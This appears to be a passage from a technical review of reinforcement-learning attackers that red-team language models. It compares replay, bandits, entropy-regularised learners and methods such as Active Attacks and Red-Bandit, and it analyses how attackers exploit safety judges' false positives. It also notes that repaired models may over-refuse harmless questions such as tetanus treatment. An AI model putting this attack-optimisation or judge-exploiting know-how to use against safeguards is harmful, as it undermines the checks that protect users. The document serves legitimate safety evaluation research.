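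Replay lets the critic learn more from past attempts, but it adds no new evidence. If an operation has succeeded in two of three attempts, replaying them a thousand times moves the critic's estimate closer to 67%, whatever the true rate is. Distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 40% one with an ordinary statistical test takes about 350 attempts with each operation (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level). A critic can reduce this number by generalising across similar prompts, but extra gradient updates alone can't.

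### When stored attempts mislead the attacker

Noisy scores lead to overestimated values. Suppose all five operations succeed 30% of the time and the attacker has tried each ten times. On average, the operation with the best record will appear to succeed 47% of the time. A learner that builds its targets from the highest estimate passes this error back to earlier steps. SAC's twin critics only partly protect against this, because both learn from the same lucky scores. Taking the smaller of their estimates removes errors that differ between the two networks but leaves errors that are already in the data.

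A judge's systematic mistakes are even harder to correct. If the judge gives a harmless response a high score, replay reuses that score in every update that samples it. An on-policy learner uses the same judge, but it at least collects new scores for the attacks it is currently most likely to generate.

With a sparse reward, replay is also useless until the buffer contains a successful attack, because every stored reward is zero until then. A dense reward can help, as can filling the buffer with successful attacks from other sources before training starts.

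Once the attacker has some successes, it can rely too heavily on a few of them. *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attacker that receives past successes as examples when it rewrites a prompt. The system often retrieved the same few high-scoring strategies, and the attacker came to rely on similar rewrites. Choosing some examples at random improved variety and success. A replay buffer that favours high rewards carries the same risk, although its examples are used in gradient updates rather than in the attacker's input.

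The most serious failure occurs when the target changes. Suppose an operation succeeded in 8,000 of 10,000 stored attempts, and the developer then repairs the model so that the operation succeeds only 10% of the time. After 100 new attempts, the buffer's average success rate is still 79%. An on-policy learner's next batch would reflect the new rate. A hosted model can change without notice, so an attacker with a large buffer needs a way to detect changes, such as retesting a few old successes.

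Yun and colleagues deliberately change the target and empty the replay buffer each time, so they lose the query savings from replay. They also designed their procedure to work with PPO and REINFORCE, which don't need a replay buffer, so its success alone is not evidence that replay helps.

### PPO against double Q-learning

Mohammedalamen and colleagues ran the closest controlled test of off-policy learning in attack search. They compared PPO with double Q-learning, which has a replay buffer and no separate actor. Double Q-learning uses one network to pick the best next action and a delayed copy to estimate that action's value, which reduces overestimation. Both learners chose among the same rewriting operations, used the same helper and reward, and ran with five random seeds each.

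Double Q-learning and PPO performed about equally well against all four targets with the same number of interactions, so replay didn't visibly reduce the number of queries needed. Doubling the number of operations from five to ten hurt both learners, so replay didn't make up for having less data per operation either.

This was a weak test of heavy replay, though, because the off-policy Q-learner may have reused its data less than on-policy PPO, which went over each batch four times. The Q-learner drew 32 stored attempts every four steps, so it used each attempt eight times on average if every step stored one. But the set-up attacked up to twenty questions in parallel, and if each counted as a separate attempt, the average could be as low as 0.4.

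The Q-learner also used many queries for exploration. It at first chose all operations at random and reduced the random share to 5% over 5,000 steps, so about 2,600 of those steps were random. SAC would explore differently, giving more probability to operations with higher estimated values. The PPO learner had a small entropy bonus (weight 0.01), so the test does not compare learning with and without entropy.

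Mohammedalamen and colleagues' new element is a Q-learner that chooses rewrites against a generative model without a separate actor. Their broader claim to be the first, as far as they know, to apply value-based deep reinforcement learning to red-teaming language models is true at most in a narrow sense. Guo and colleagues used soft Q-learning to attack a text classifier in 2021, and the attacker models in *RedTWIZ* and in Ikramullah and colleagues' work learn Q-values alongside a separate actor.

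The choice of reward mattered more than the choice of learner. The next table gives the PPO attacker's success rates without safeguard models. An attack counted as a success if the response had a similarity of at least 0.7 to a reference answer and contained no refusal phrase.

| Target | Unmodified requests | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
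| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 31.4% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% | 63.1% | 46.4% |
| Tiny-aya | 38.8% | 59.2% | 49.4% |

The dense reward worked better on the two Llama models, and the sparse reward worked better on the other two. Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest that the Llama models refuse more often, which leaves an attacker trained on the sparse reward with too few successes to learn from. On easier targets, they suggest, the dense reward leads the attacker to optimise a similarity score at the expense of actual success.

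The definition of the reward may also be responsible. The paper describes the dense reward as the average similarity over the questions in one place and as the highest similarity in another. If the attacker received the highest, one good response out of twenty would earn nearly the full reward, and the attacker would gain little by finding a template that works for the rest. The sparse reward averages successes over all the questions, so it favours templates that work broadly.

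Other changes to the reward did not help. Adding a bonus of 10 or 20 for reaching a similarity threshold made no measurable difference on most targets and slightly worsened results on Qwen. Subtracting 1 from the similarity, so that every reward was negative or zero, also worsened results.

Training on 20 harmful questions gave better results than training on 5, 50 or all 520. Mohammedalamen and colleagues expected a very small set to cause overfitting and a very large one to make learning confusing. They don't describe separate test questions, though, and if they measured success on the training questions, overfitting can't explain why training on five gave the worst results. It may matter more that 20 was their standard setting, so they had probably tuned the learners for it.

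Tuning also uses queries. For double Q-learning, the search covered four step sizes and six intervals for updating the delayed copy, with three runs per configuration, so a full grid takes 72 training runs before the reported experiment begins. An algorithm that halves the queries per run but needs twice as many tuning runs saves nothing overall.

### More machines, less waiting

*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) uses replay mainly to save time, since an on-policy method would have to stop training while it waited for fresh prompts. Some processors, called searchers, continually generate prompts and score the target's responses. Another processor, the trainer, draws these attempts from a shared buffer and updates the attacker. The searchers use a slightly outdated copy of the attacker, which they replace every ten updates in the red-teaming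 runs.

They added this arrangement to the first stage of Lee and colleagues' attacker and compared the modified version with the original code. GPU-hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the running time in hours, roughly measure total computation.

| Attacker and method | Processors | Hours | GPU-hours | Success rate | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, original | 1 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 96.6% | 0.65 |
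| GPT-2, asynchronous | 4 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 94.5% | 0.42 |
| GPT-2, asynchronous | 16 | 2.5 | 40.0 | 96.0% | 0.45 |
| GPT-2, asynchronous | 64 | 2.9 | 185.6 | 97.6% | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, original | 1 | 37.4 | 37.4 | 100.0% | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, asynchronous | 8 | 5.7 | 45.6 | 98.1% | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, asynchronous, larger buffer | 8 | 5.7 | 45.6 | 94.8% | 0.37 |

Asynchronous training was roughly seven times as fast, but only the four-processor run also reduced total computing, and its attacks were much less varied than the original's. With Llama, the asynchronous runs used about a fifth more GPU-hours and produced slightly more varied attacks. The asynchronous version also discards the oldest prompts when its buffer is full, whereas the original code discards the lowest-scoring ones.

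Bartoldson and colleagues don't report query counts, but their larger runs almost certainly used far more queries than the smaller ones. Every run made 5,000 updates, while the number of searchers apparently rose from two to 62. If each searcher wrote at the same speed in every run, the largest run sent about 53 times as many queries as the smallest. Its success rate was three percentage points higher, and its attacks were somewhat more varied. Someone running the target on their own hardware might accept that trade-off, but someone paying for each call to a hosted model probably would not.

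The test of old data used summarisation instead of red-teaming. The model's summaries beat the reference summaries 67% of the time when 40% of the draws prioritised recent attempts, 82% when 50% did, and 80% when 60% did. On mathematics problems, training worked best when nearly all the data was recent. A learner can evidently use some old data safely, but the right amount depends on the task. Old data might harm SAC more than trajectory balance, because SAC's critics can pass errors from one step to another.

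### A learner that looks only one step ahead

Attack search may not need SAC's multi-step values. A contextual bandit is a simpler learner that predicts only the immediate reward of each option in the current situation. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used one to choose what an attacker model should try.

Their system uses public collections of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics. In each trial, it forms 500 random combinations of a request and a tactic, and a network with only 2,201 weights predicts each one's chance of success. A fixed attacker model writes a prompt from the chosen combination, the target responds, and a judge marks the result as a success or failure. The network then takes one gradient step on the results of all trials so far. This reuses old data much as a replay buffer does, and the data stays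 valid because neither the attacker model nor the target changes.

The bandit explores by Thompson sampling. For each combination, it estimates an average reward and the uncertainty in that estimate, draws a random number from the corresponding normal distribution, and picks the combination with the highest draw. If combination A has an estimated reward of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and B has 0.4 with 0.2, the bandit picks B about 31% of the time. As it learns more about B, the uncertainty shrinks and it picks B less often, unless B's estimated reward rises. An entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient, by contrast, keeps giving probability to weak options even after the attacker has estimated their rewards precisely.

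Zymet and colleagues compared random choice with a cautious bandit, which explores widely, and an aggressive one, which soon concentrates on what works. The table gives the number of successes in 10,000 trials and, in brackets, the number of different harmful requests among them.

| Target | Random choice | Cautious bandit | Aggressive bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,521 (2,408) | 3,626 (3,021) | 5,673 (2,613) |
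| Llama-3-70B | 876 (864) | 1,552 (1,321) | 4,500 (1,052) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,830 (1,763) | 2,465 (2,240) | 5,579 (1,900) |

These counts include the trials used for learning, so there are no separate training queries to add. Against Llama-3-70B, the aggressive bandit needed 2.2 trials per success and random choice needed 11.4. When only successes on different harmful requests are counted, those figures become 9.5 and 11.6, and the cautious bandit does best at 7.6. The saving over random choice therefore falls from about 80% with the aggressive bandit to about a third with the cautious one.

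Much of the aggressive bandit's gain probably comes from choosing easier requests. It narrowed its range of requests far more than its range of tactics, and Zymet and colleagues infer that the targets resisted particular kinds of request more than particular tactics. An attacker that must work through a fixed list of requests can't save queries this way.

On HarmBench's fixed list of 400 requests, the bandit's reported success rate is 100% against Mistral-7B and 93.4% against Llama-3-70B. But it had up to 150 attempts at each request after training. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, 150 attempts would still produce at least one success for about 95% of requests, so these rates are weak evidence that the method saves queries. The figures for competing methods come from an earlier paper.

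Simulations with the bandit took 10 to 12 hours, about as long as with random choice, because the three language models used nearly all the computation. The bandit's number of weights mattered less than how its input was encoded. It learned faster when sentences with similar meanings had similar encodings, because it could then apply one result to many related combinations.

The experiment shows that learning from immediate rewards can beat random choice by a wide margin. It doesn't test whether multi-step values would help, because Zymet and colleagues didn't include a multi-step learner and each trial was self-contained. The counts also appear to come from one run per setting. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) also uses bandit algorithms to choose among known attacks, so one-step learners are a natural baseline for any SAC attacker with a short list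 of operations.

### A comparison that would settle the question

Evidence from other fixed systems could help, such as searches for crashes in a driving simulator, where the driving software doesn't change and every simulation takes time to run. A controlled comparison of SAC with PPO there would show whether replay reduces the number of simulations needed when failures are rare. Driving probably suits SAC better than text does, though, because the positions and speeds of other vehicles are continuous and a simulator can repeat a run exactly. Versions of SAC have also outperformed PPO on ordinary control tasks and Atari games, but those results are less relevant because the tasks don't involve searching for rare failures.

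A direct test would compare SAC, double Q-learning, PPO, a contextual bandit and random choice, all with the same rewriting operations, frozen helper, target, reward and judge. Comparing SAC with double Q-learning would help separate the effect of entropy from that of replay, and the bandit would test whether looking ahead is worthwhile. Setting SAC's discount factor to zero would test the same thing with fewer other differences. Each learner would need at least five random seeds and the same amount of tuning, done on a target other than the one used in the test.

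The main result would be a curve showing the number of different successful attacks against total queries, including those used in training and failed attempts. A second judge that supplied none of the rewards should determine which attacks count, and each apparent success should work again when repeated. At 20,000 queries per run, testing five learners with five seeds each would take 500,000 queries, less than a third of the roughly 1.6 million that Lee and colleagues' method uses to train a single attacker.

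## How well learned attack policies hold up when conditions change

An attack success rate applies to one attacker, one set of requests, one target, one judge and often a single training run. People who rely on it usually want to know something broader, such as whether the attacker will still find failures after the developer repairs the model. Entropy should help here too, because an attacker that uses several kinds of attack can fall back on the others when one stops working. A theorem supports this idea but doesn't cover everything attack search needs.

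### Five separate tests

An attacker can pass one test of robustness and fail another, so it helps to change one condition at a time.

- New test requests show whether the attacker has learned a method or only what works on its training requests. Ikramullah and colleagues trained on requests from one dataset and tested on another.
- Another target model shows whether the attacks depend on one model's peculiarities. Lee and colleagues tried their attacker's prompts on ten models that it had not trained against.
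- A repaired target is the same model after its developer has trained it to refuse known attacks. Lee and colleagues ran this test, and so did Yun and colleagues.
- Another judge, which supplied none of the training reward, shows whether the attacker has learned to exploit the first one. Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Bandit*, trained with one classifier and scored the results with others.
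- Another random seed means repeating the whole training run with different random numbers. Lee and colleagues did five runs, and Yun and colleagues did three.

No attack study appears to run all five tests. Ikramullah and colleagues tested their SAC attacker on new requests but not with another judge. The attacker's success rate varies widely between targets, but they trained against one target at a time, so the variation presumably reflects how hard each target is to attack, not how well one policy transfers.

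Results also depend on whether the attacker is allowed to keep learning under the new conditions. Freezing the attacker's policy tests how well that policy holds up, while retraining from scratch tests only the training method.

Repeating a run is conceptually the simplest of the five tests, and it can overturn a result. In Yun and colleagues' experiments, the untuned Gemma-3-4B withstood 33.3% of the attacks from PPO with a novelty reward, with a standard deviation of 47.1 points across three seeds. Those figures almost certainly mean that the attacker succeeded nearly every time in two runs and hardly ever in the third, so its average success rate of 67% is not close to the result of any single run.

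### The robustness that entropy guarantees

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that maximising reward plus entropy protects a policy against an opponent who changes the rewards after seeing the policy. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) had already connected entropy maximisation to this kind of robustness. The proof is short for a single step with α = 1.

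Suppose the opponent lowers the reward of each action a by Δ(a), where a negative Δ(a) raises it. A budget ε limits the changes:

log Σₐ exp(Δ(a)) ≤ ε.

To do the most damage, the opponent spends the whole budget. The numbers q(a) = exp(Δ(a) − ε) then add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution, and Δ(a) = ε + log q(a). The policy's average reward after the change is

Σₐ π(a) [r(a) − Δ(a)] = Σₐ π(a) r(a) − Σₐ π(a) log q(a) − ε.

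The term −Σₐ π(a) log q(a) is the cross-entropy between π and q, which equals H(π) + KL(π‖q). The opponent can't push it below H(π), and gets it down to H(π) by making q equal to π. Therefore

worst-case reward = E[r(a)] + H(π) − ε.

Because ε is a constant, the policy with the highest worst-case reward also maximises reward plus entropy. The published theorem omits ε from the equation, which changes the guaranteed reward but not which policy is best.

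If two attacks each earn a reward of 1 and the budget is ln 2 (about 0.69), an attacker that always uses the same attack has zero entropy, so its guaranteed reward is 1 + 0 − 0.69 = 0.31. An attacker that splits its attempts evenly between the two has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so its guaranteed reward is 1 + 0.69 − 0.69 = 1.

The even split looks completely safe because, under this budget, the opponent can weaken one attack only by strengthening the other. Leaving both rewards unchanged already uses up the budget, since log(e⁰ + e⁰) = ln 2. If the rewards are success rates, neither can rise above 1, so the opponent can't change anything.

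A real repair might block one attack and leave the other unchanged, which takes a budget of log(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.31. The even split then has a guaranteed reward of 0.38 and would actually get 0.50, while the attacker with a single attack has a guaranteed reward of −0.31 and could get 0. The guarantee is still higher for the even split, but it is loose, and it is looser at the small entropy coefficients common in attack search. For a general coefficient α, the budget applies to Δ(a)/α, and the worst case becomes E[r(a)] + αH(π) − αε. At α = 0.1, the even split's guaranteed reward after the same repair is only 0.07. Eysenbach and Levine stress that robustness requires a relatively large entropy coefficient.

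### Why the theorem doesn't cover a new target

When an attack takes several steps, the budget limits the average change in reward over the states the policy visits, so the opponent can make large changes in a few states. This version still covers only changes in reward. In a conversation, a different target also gives different replies, which change the states that follow.

Eysenbach and Levine have a second theorem, with stricter conditions, for changes in how the target replies. Every reward must be positive, and the learner must train on a pessimistic version of the reward, which divides the reward's logarithm by the number of steps and adds the entropy of the next state. An attacker that gets 0 for a failure doesn't meet the first condition, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. No published SAC attacker trains on this pessimistic reward. Some repairs also aim to stop the target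 from ever again giving a reply it used to give. The theorem excludes targets changed in this way, because making a possible transition impossible takes an infinite budget.

Both theorems concern average reward, whereas a red-teamer often needs only one success in several tries. Suppose an attacker uses one attack 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and both always work until a repair blocks the first. Its average success rate falls to 10%, but it still has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. A little variety can therefore help a red-teamer much more than the theorems suggest. The theorems do not guarantee this, however, since a new target may block every attack the policy uses.

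The paper's experiments are in robotics and simulated control. In one, a robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put an obstacle in its way. The arm trained with SAC had learned many routes and often got round the obstacle, while the arm trained without entropy always took the same route and almost always hit it. In another, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded when the researchers moved the hole by 1.5 or 2 cm in the worst direction.

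These results show that knowing several ways to do a task helps, and the benefit could carry over to attacks. The closest parallel in red-teaming is Lee and colleagues' repetitive REINFORCE attacker, which transferred far worse than their two-stage one. But the two attackers differed in much more than entropy. A cleaner test would train SAC attackers with and without entropy regularisation, then block the operation each one uses most.

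### Repairing the target during the search

Active Attacks (Yun et al., ICML 2026) repairs the target during the attacker's training. The attacker trains with trajectory balance for 5,000 steps. After every 1,000 steps, the researchers repair the target, empty the replay buffer and reset the attacker to its starting weights. They reset the attacker because one that has specialised in one kind of attack tends to return to it. They keep the successful prompts from every round in a separate collection and, at the end, train a new attacker to imitate all of them.

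Yun and colleagues compared this method with Lee and colleagues' method, which also ends with imitation but does not change the target. Both methods made the same number of scored attempts. Yun and colleagues' headline result is a rise in "cross-attack success" from 0.07% to 31.28%, but the two figures describe different attackers on different targets, so they do not show how much a single attacker improved.

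Active Attacks and a baseline attacker were compared on two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, one trained to refuse the baseline's prompts and the other trained to refuse those from Active Attacks. Each attacker was tested on the copy trained to refuse the other's prompts. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time and the baseline 0.07% of the time.

Dividing one figure by the other gives the paper's ratio of about 440, which is misleading because the denominator is close to zero. If each of the three runs tested 1,024 prompts, as the figures suggest, 0.07% is two successes in 3,072 attempts. With one success the ratio would have been about 960, and with three it would have been about 320. The results for the other targets confirm that the ratio is unstable.

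| Target | Active Attacks against the copy trained on baseline prompts | Baseline against the copy trained on Active Attacks prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.28% | 0.07% | about 440 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.80% | 0.00% | undefined |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.17% | 0.65% | 40 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.32% | 0.26% | 120 |

The difference in percentage points is a better summary because it stays between 24 and 31 on all four targets. But the 31.28% for Qwen has a standard deviation of 25.5 points across seeds, so the advantage in any one run could be much larger or smaller.

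Against the unrepaired Qwen model, the Active Attacks attacker succeeded 77.4% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the baseline. It is better at finding failures that remain after the model has been repaired using the baseline's prompts. Yun and colleagues repaired the target and reset the attacker together, so we can't tell from their results how much each step contributes.

### Whether the repaired models are safer

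The second headline figure is the average defence rate, the share of attacks that a model withstands. It is 39.59% for unrepaired models, 91.00% for models repaired by training on the baseline's prompts, and 99.71% for those trained on prompts from Active Attacks. Each figure averages over four targets and six attackers, including the two that supplied the training prompts.

Over half of the improvement comes from attacks by Active Attacks itself. A gap there is unsurprising, because only one set of models had trained on that attacker's prompts. A fairer test leaves out both of the attackers being compared, and the average then rises from 94.1% to 99.7%. Most of that improvement comes from REINFORCE and PPO, because the other two attackers hardly ever succeed even against unrepaired models.

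A high defence rate can also mean that a model refuses too much, since a model that refuses everything scores 100%. Yun and colleagues found that the repaired Qwen model's scores barely changed on six general benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, but those benchmarks don't measure whether it refuses harmless requests. The prompts that Active Attacks found include a question about the standard treatment for tetanus, which the classifier labelled as unsafe specialised advice. Training a model to refuse such questions would make it less useful without making it any safer.

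The prompts also helped to repair models that the attacker had not trained against. Yun and colleagues used prompts found against the small Qwen model to train nine others, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The defence rate of Llama-3.3-70B was 99.3% after this training, compared with 70.5% after training on the baseline's prompts. The baseline's prompts did as well only for Llama-3.1-8B. However, the attackers in this test had all trained against the small model, and an attacker trained against the repaired 70-billion-parameter model might find failures that they missed.

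Repairing the Qwen target added 1 hour 18 minutes to 22 hours 34 minutes of other training, an increase of 5.76%. These are times on the researchers' own hardware. The method changes the target's weights, so a tester with only query access to a hosted model can't use it.

### Adapting to a new target at test time

Ziakas and colleagues train an attacker, Red-Bandit, without any target and let it adapt to each target during the attack instead of retraining it. Red-Bandit has ten experts, each writing prompts in one style, such as slang, role play or a historical scenario. The experts share one language model, Mistral-7B, but each adds its own small set of trained weights. They are trained with GRPO, with a reward of 1 whenever Llama Guard labels the prompt itself as unsafe.

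Rewarding unsafe prompts requires no queries to a target model, so the experts can't overfit to one, but a target may still refuse a prompt that looks unsafe. In a side experiment on a single attacker, this reward did better than rewarding unsafe responses. The success rate within twenty tries rose from 46% to 56% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 76% to 82% on a Qwen model, and training time fell from 42 hours to 24. Some test requests overlapped with the training data, which could inflate all of these success rates.

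At test time, the experts stay frozen and a bandit chooses among them according to how the target responds. One version, ε-greedy, uses the expert with the best record 90% of the time and picks at random otherwise. The other, called upper confidence bound (UCB), picks the expert with the highest value of

success rate so far + √2 · √(ln t / n),

where t is the total number of tries and n is the number with that expert. Suppose that after 100 tries one expert has succeeded in 60% of 40 tries and another in 40% of five. Their scores are 1.08 and 1.76, so UCB picks the second, whose success rate is much less certain.

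The table compares the UCB version with Atoxia, an earlier attacker trained by reinforcement learning, on test requests that Red-Bandit had not trained on. Ziakas and colleagues took Atoxia's figures from the Atoxia paper.

| Target | Atoxia, one try | Red-Bandit, one try | Atoxia, ten tries | Red-Bandit, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.1% | 70.2% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 82.7% | 63.5% | 92.3% | 100.0% |
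| Llama-2-7B | 18.3% | 33.7% | 41.4% | 99.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 61.4% | 30.8% | 92.7% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.6% | 24.0% | 88.3% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.2% | 29.8% | 82.4% | 93.3% |

Red-Bandit did worse than Atoxia on five of the six targets with one try per request, but better on all six with ten. The greater variety of its attacks probably explains much of this reversal. If Atoxia's tries against GPT-4o were independent, at least one of ten would succeed for 99.9% of requests. The actual figure is 82.4%, so its repeated tries evidently tend to fail on the same requests. Red-Bandit's 93.3% is much closer to the 97% that independence would give, as one would expect when the style of attack changes between tries.

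The evidence that the bandit adapts is weaker. Against Llama-3.1-8B, with one try per request, Ziakas and colleagues measured success with and without each part of the system:

| | Experts chosen at random | Experts chosen by the bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Without reinforcement learning | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| With reinforcement learning | 55.8% | 58.7% |

The bandit adds 12.4 percentage points to untrained experts but only 2.9 to trained ones, and 2.9 points is three of the 104 test requests. Red-Bandit does best with ten tries, but the comparison doesn't include random choice with ten tries. Against GPT-4o, UCB gave every style between 7% and 24% of the tries, so it stayed fairly close to random choice.

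Ziakas and colleagues also propose using the bandit's choices to diagnose a target's weaknesses, but its UCB and ε-greedy versions often point to different ones. Against GPT-4o, UCB used historical scenarios most, while ε-greedy used slang most. Their most-used styles also differed for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. An early lucky success can make ε-greedy settle on one style, so a diagnosis should at least be repeatable with another seed. The paper does not report how results vary across seeds.

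### How an attacker learns the judge's errors

All of these figures depend on a judge, and an attacker trained on a judge's scores learns whatever raises those scores. Suppose an attacker can write two kinds of prompt. Kind A prompts draw a harmful response 30% of the time. The judge recognises 90% of these responses and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, so the average reward is 0.305. Kind B prompts never draw a harmful response, but the judge wrongly flags 40% of the replies, so the average reward is higher, at 0.40.

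An attacker that starts with an even split has a reported success rate of 35% and a true rate of 15%. The optimal maximum-entropy policy at α = 0.1 uses kind B 72% of the time. Training therefore raises the reported rate slightly, to 37%, but roughly halves the rate at which the attacker finds real failures, to 8%. Without entropy, the reported rate would be 40% and the true rate zero, so entropy reduces the fall in the true rate but doesn't prevent it.

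*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that judges often mistake harmless responses for harmful ones. The researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The StrongREJECT judge selected the responses it considered harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of them. They found only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses. The labellers used a fairly broad definition of harm, which included partial compliance and incorrect instructions.

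The researchers then tested four other judges on a set of responses that was half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on direct requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 58% on direct requests to a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the threshold for calling a response harmful wouldn't solve the problem. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful response above a randomly chosen harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, while random scoring would do so 50% of the time.

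The study included only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that are easy to classify. The results therefore don't show that judges are no better than chance on ordinary responses. The study also excluded harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed. But a trained attacker concentrates on responses that its judge flags, so the selected set resembles the responses that matter in attack search.

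An attack can exploit a judge's errors without any training. Best-of-N sampling sends the target up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and counts a success if the judge flags any response as harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, and its errors are independent, the attack will appear to succeed on 63% of requests even if the target never gives a harmful response. In one comparison, best-of-N sampling had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for the judge's errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* calls exploiting errors through repeated sampling implicit judge hacking. In explicit judge hacking, an attack uses the judge's scores to improve itself, so all the reinforcement-learning attackers that train on judged responses are open to it.

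### What independent scoring can fix

The usual safeguard is to score the attacks with a second judge that was not used to compute the reward. In the two-kind example, if the second judge wrongly flags only 5% of the replies to kind B, its measured success rate would be 12%, and the gap from the first judge's 37% would reveal the problem. This check fails if the second judge has the same weakness as the first, because its measured rate would also be 37%.

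Judges often share weaknesses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when three of the four judges were wrong about a response, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Taking a majority vote or an average therefore doesn't remove these errors.

This weakens Ziakas and colleagues' argument that their strong results suggest the attacker hadn't exploited Llama Guard. They trained with Llama Guard but measured success with a search for refusal phrases and the HarmBench classifier. The phrase search counts any reply without a listed phrase as a success, even an irrelevant one, and the HarmBench classifier may share some of Llama Guard's errors. They also excluded GPT-4o as a judge because it marked many apparent successes as safe, but its verdict seems reasonable in the example they give, a reply about how to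 research car theft and its prevention.

Yun and colleagues rely even more heavily on one judge. Llama-Guard-2 supplied the reward, measured success and sorted the prompts into categories of harm, and it received at most thirty tokens of each response. When they repeated the training with another classifier, HarmAug-Guard, Active Attacks again found more successful prompts than the baseline, 87.4% against 82.0%. This shows that the method can work with another reward, but not that a second judge would classify the attacks found with the first as successful. The Active Attacks result, 87.35% with a standard deviation of 0.15, is identical to one the paper reports for the original classifier, so one of the two may be a copying error.

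Human labels on a sample of flagged responses are a more dependable check and need no further queries to the target. They estimate the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. If 22 of 100 flagged responses are harmful, the true precision is probably between 15% and 31%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the reported success rate by this precision. The correction doesn't add back harmful responses that the judge missed, and the labelled sample has to come from the trained attacker's own output. In the two-kind example, precision falls from 38% before training to 20% afterwards, so using the earlier figure would make the corrected success rate almost double what it should be.

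The paper also recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request before counting it as a success. If the judge has a precision of 22% and its errors are independent, five flagged responses include at least one harmful one 71% of the time, and ten do so 92% of the time. Collecting several responses works less well with a learned attacker, which may repeat whatever caused the judge's first error.

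Choosing requests that are easier to judge helps a little. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes ReliableBench, a subset of the 41 requests on which the judges did best. Their average accuracy on it is still only 70%, and the labels used to measure that accuracy were also used to choose the requests. Where a program can check the outcome directly, an attacker can't earn the reward with a reply that merely sounds harmful, though it can still exploit a flaw in the check.
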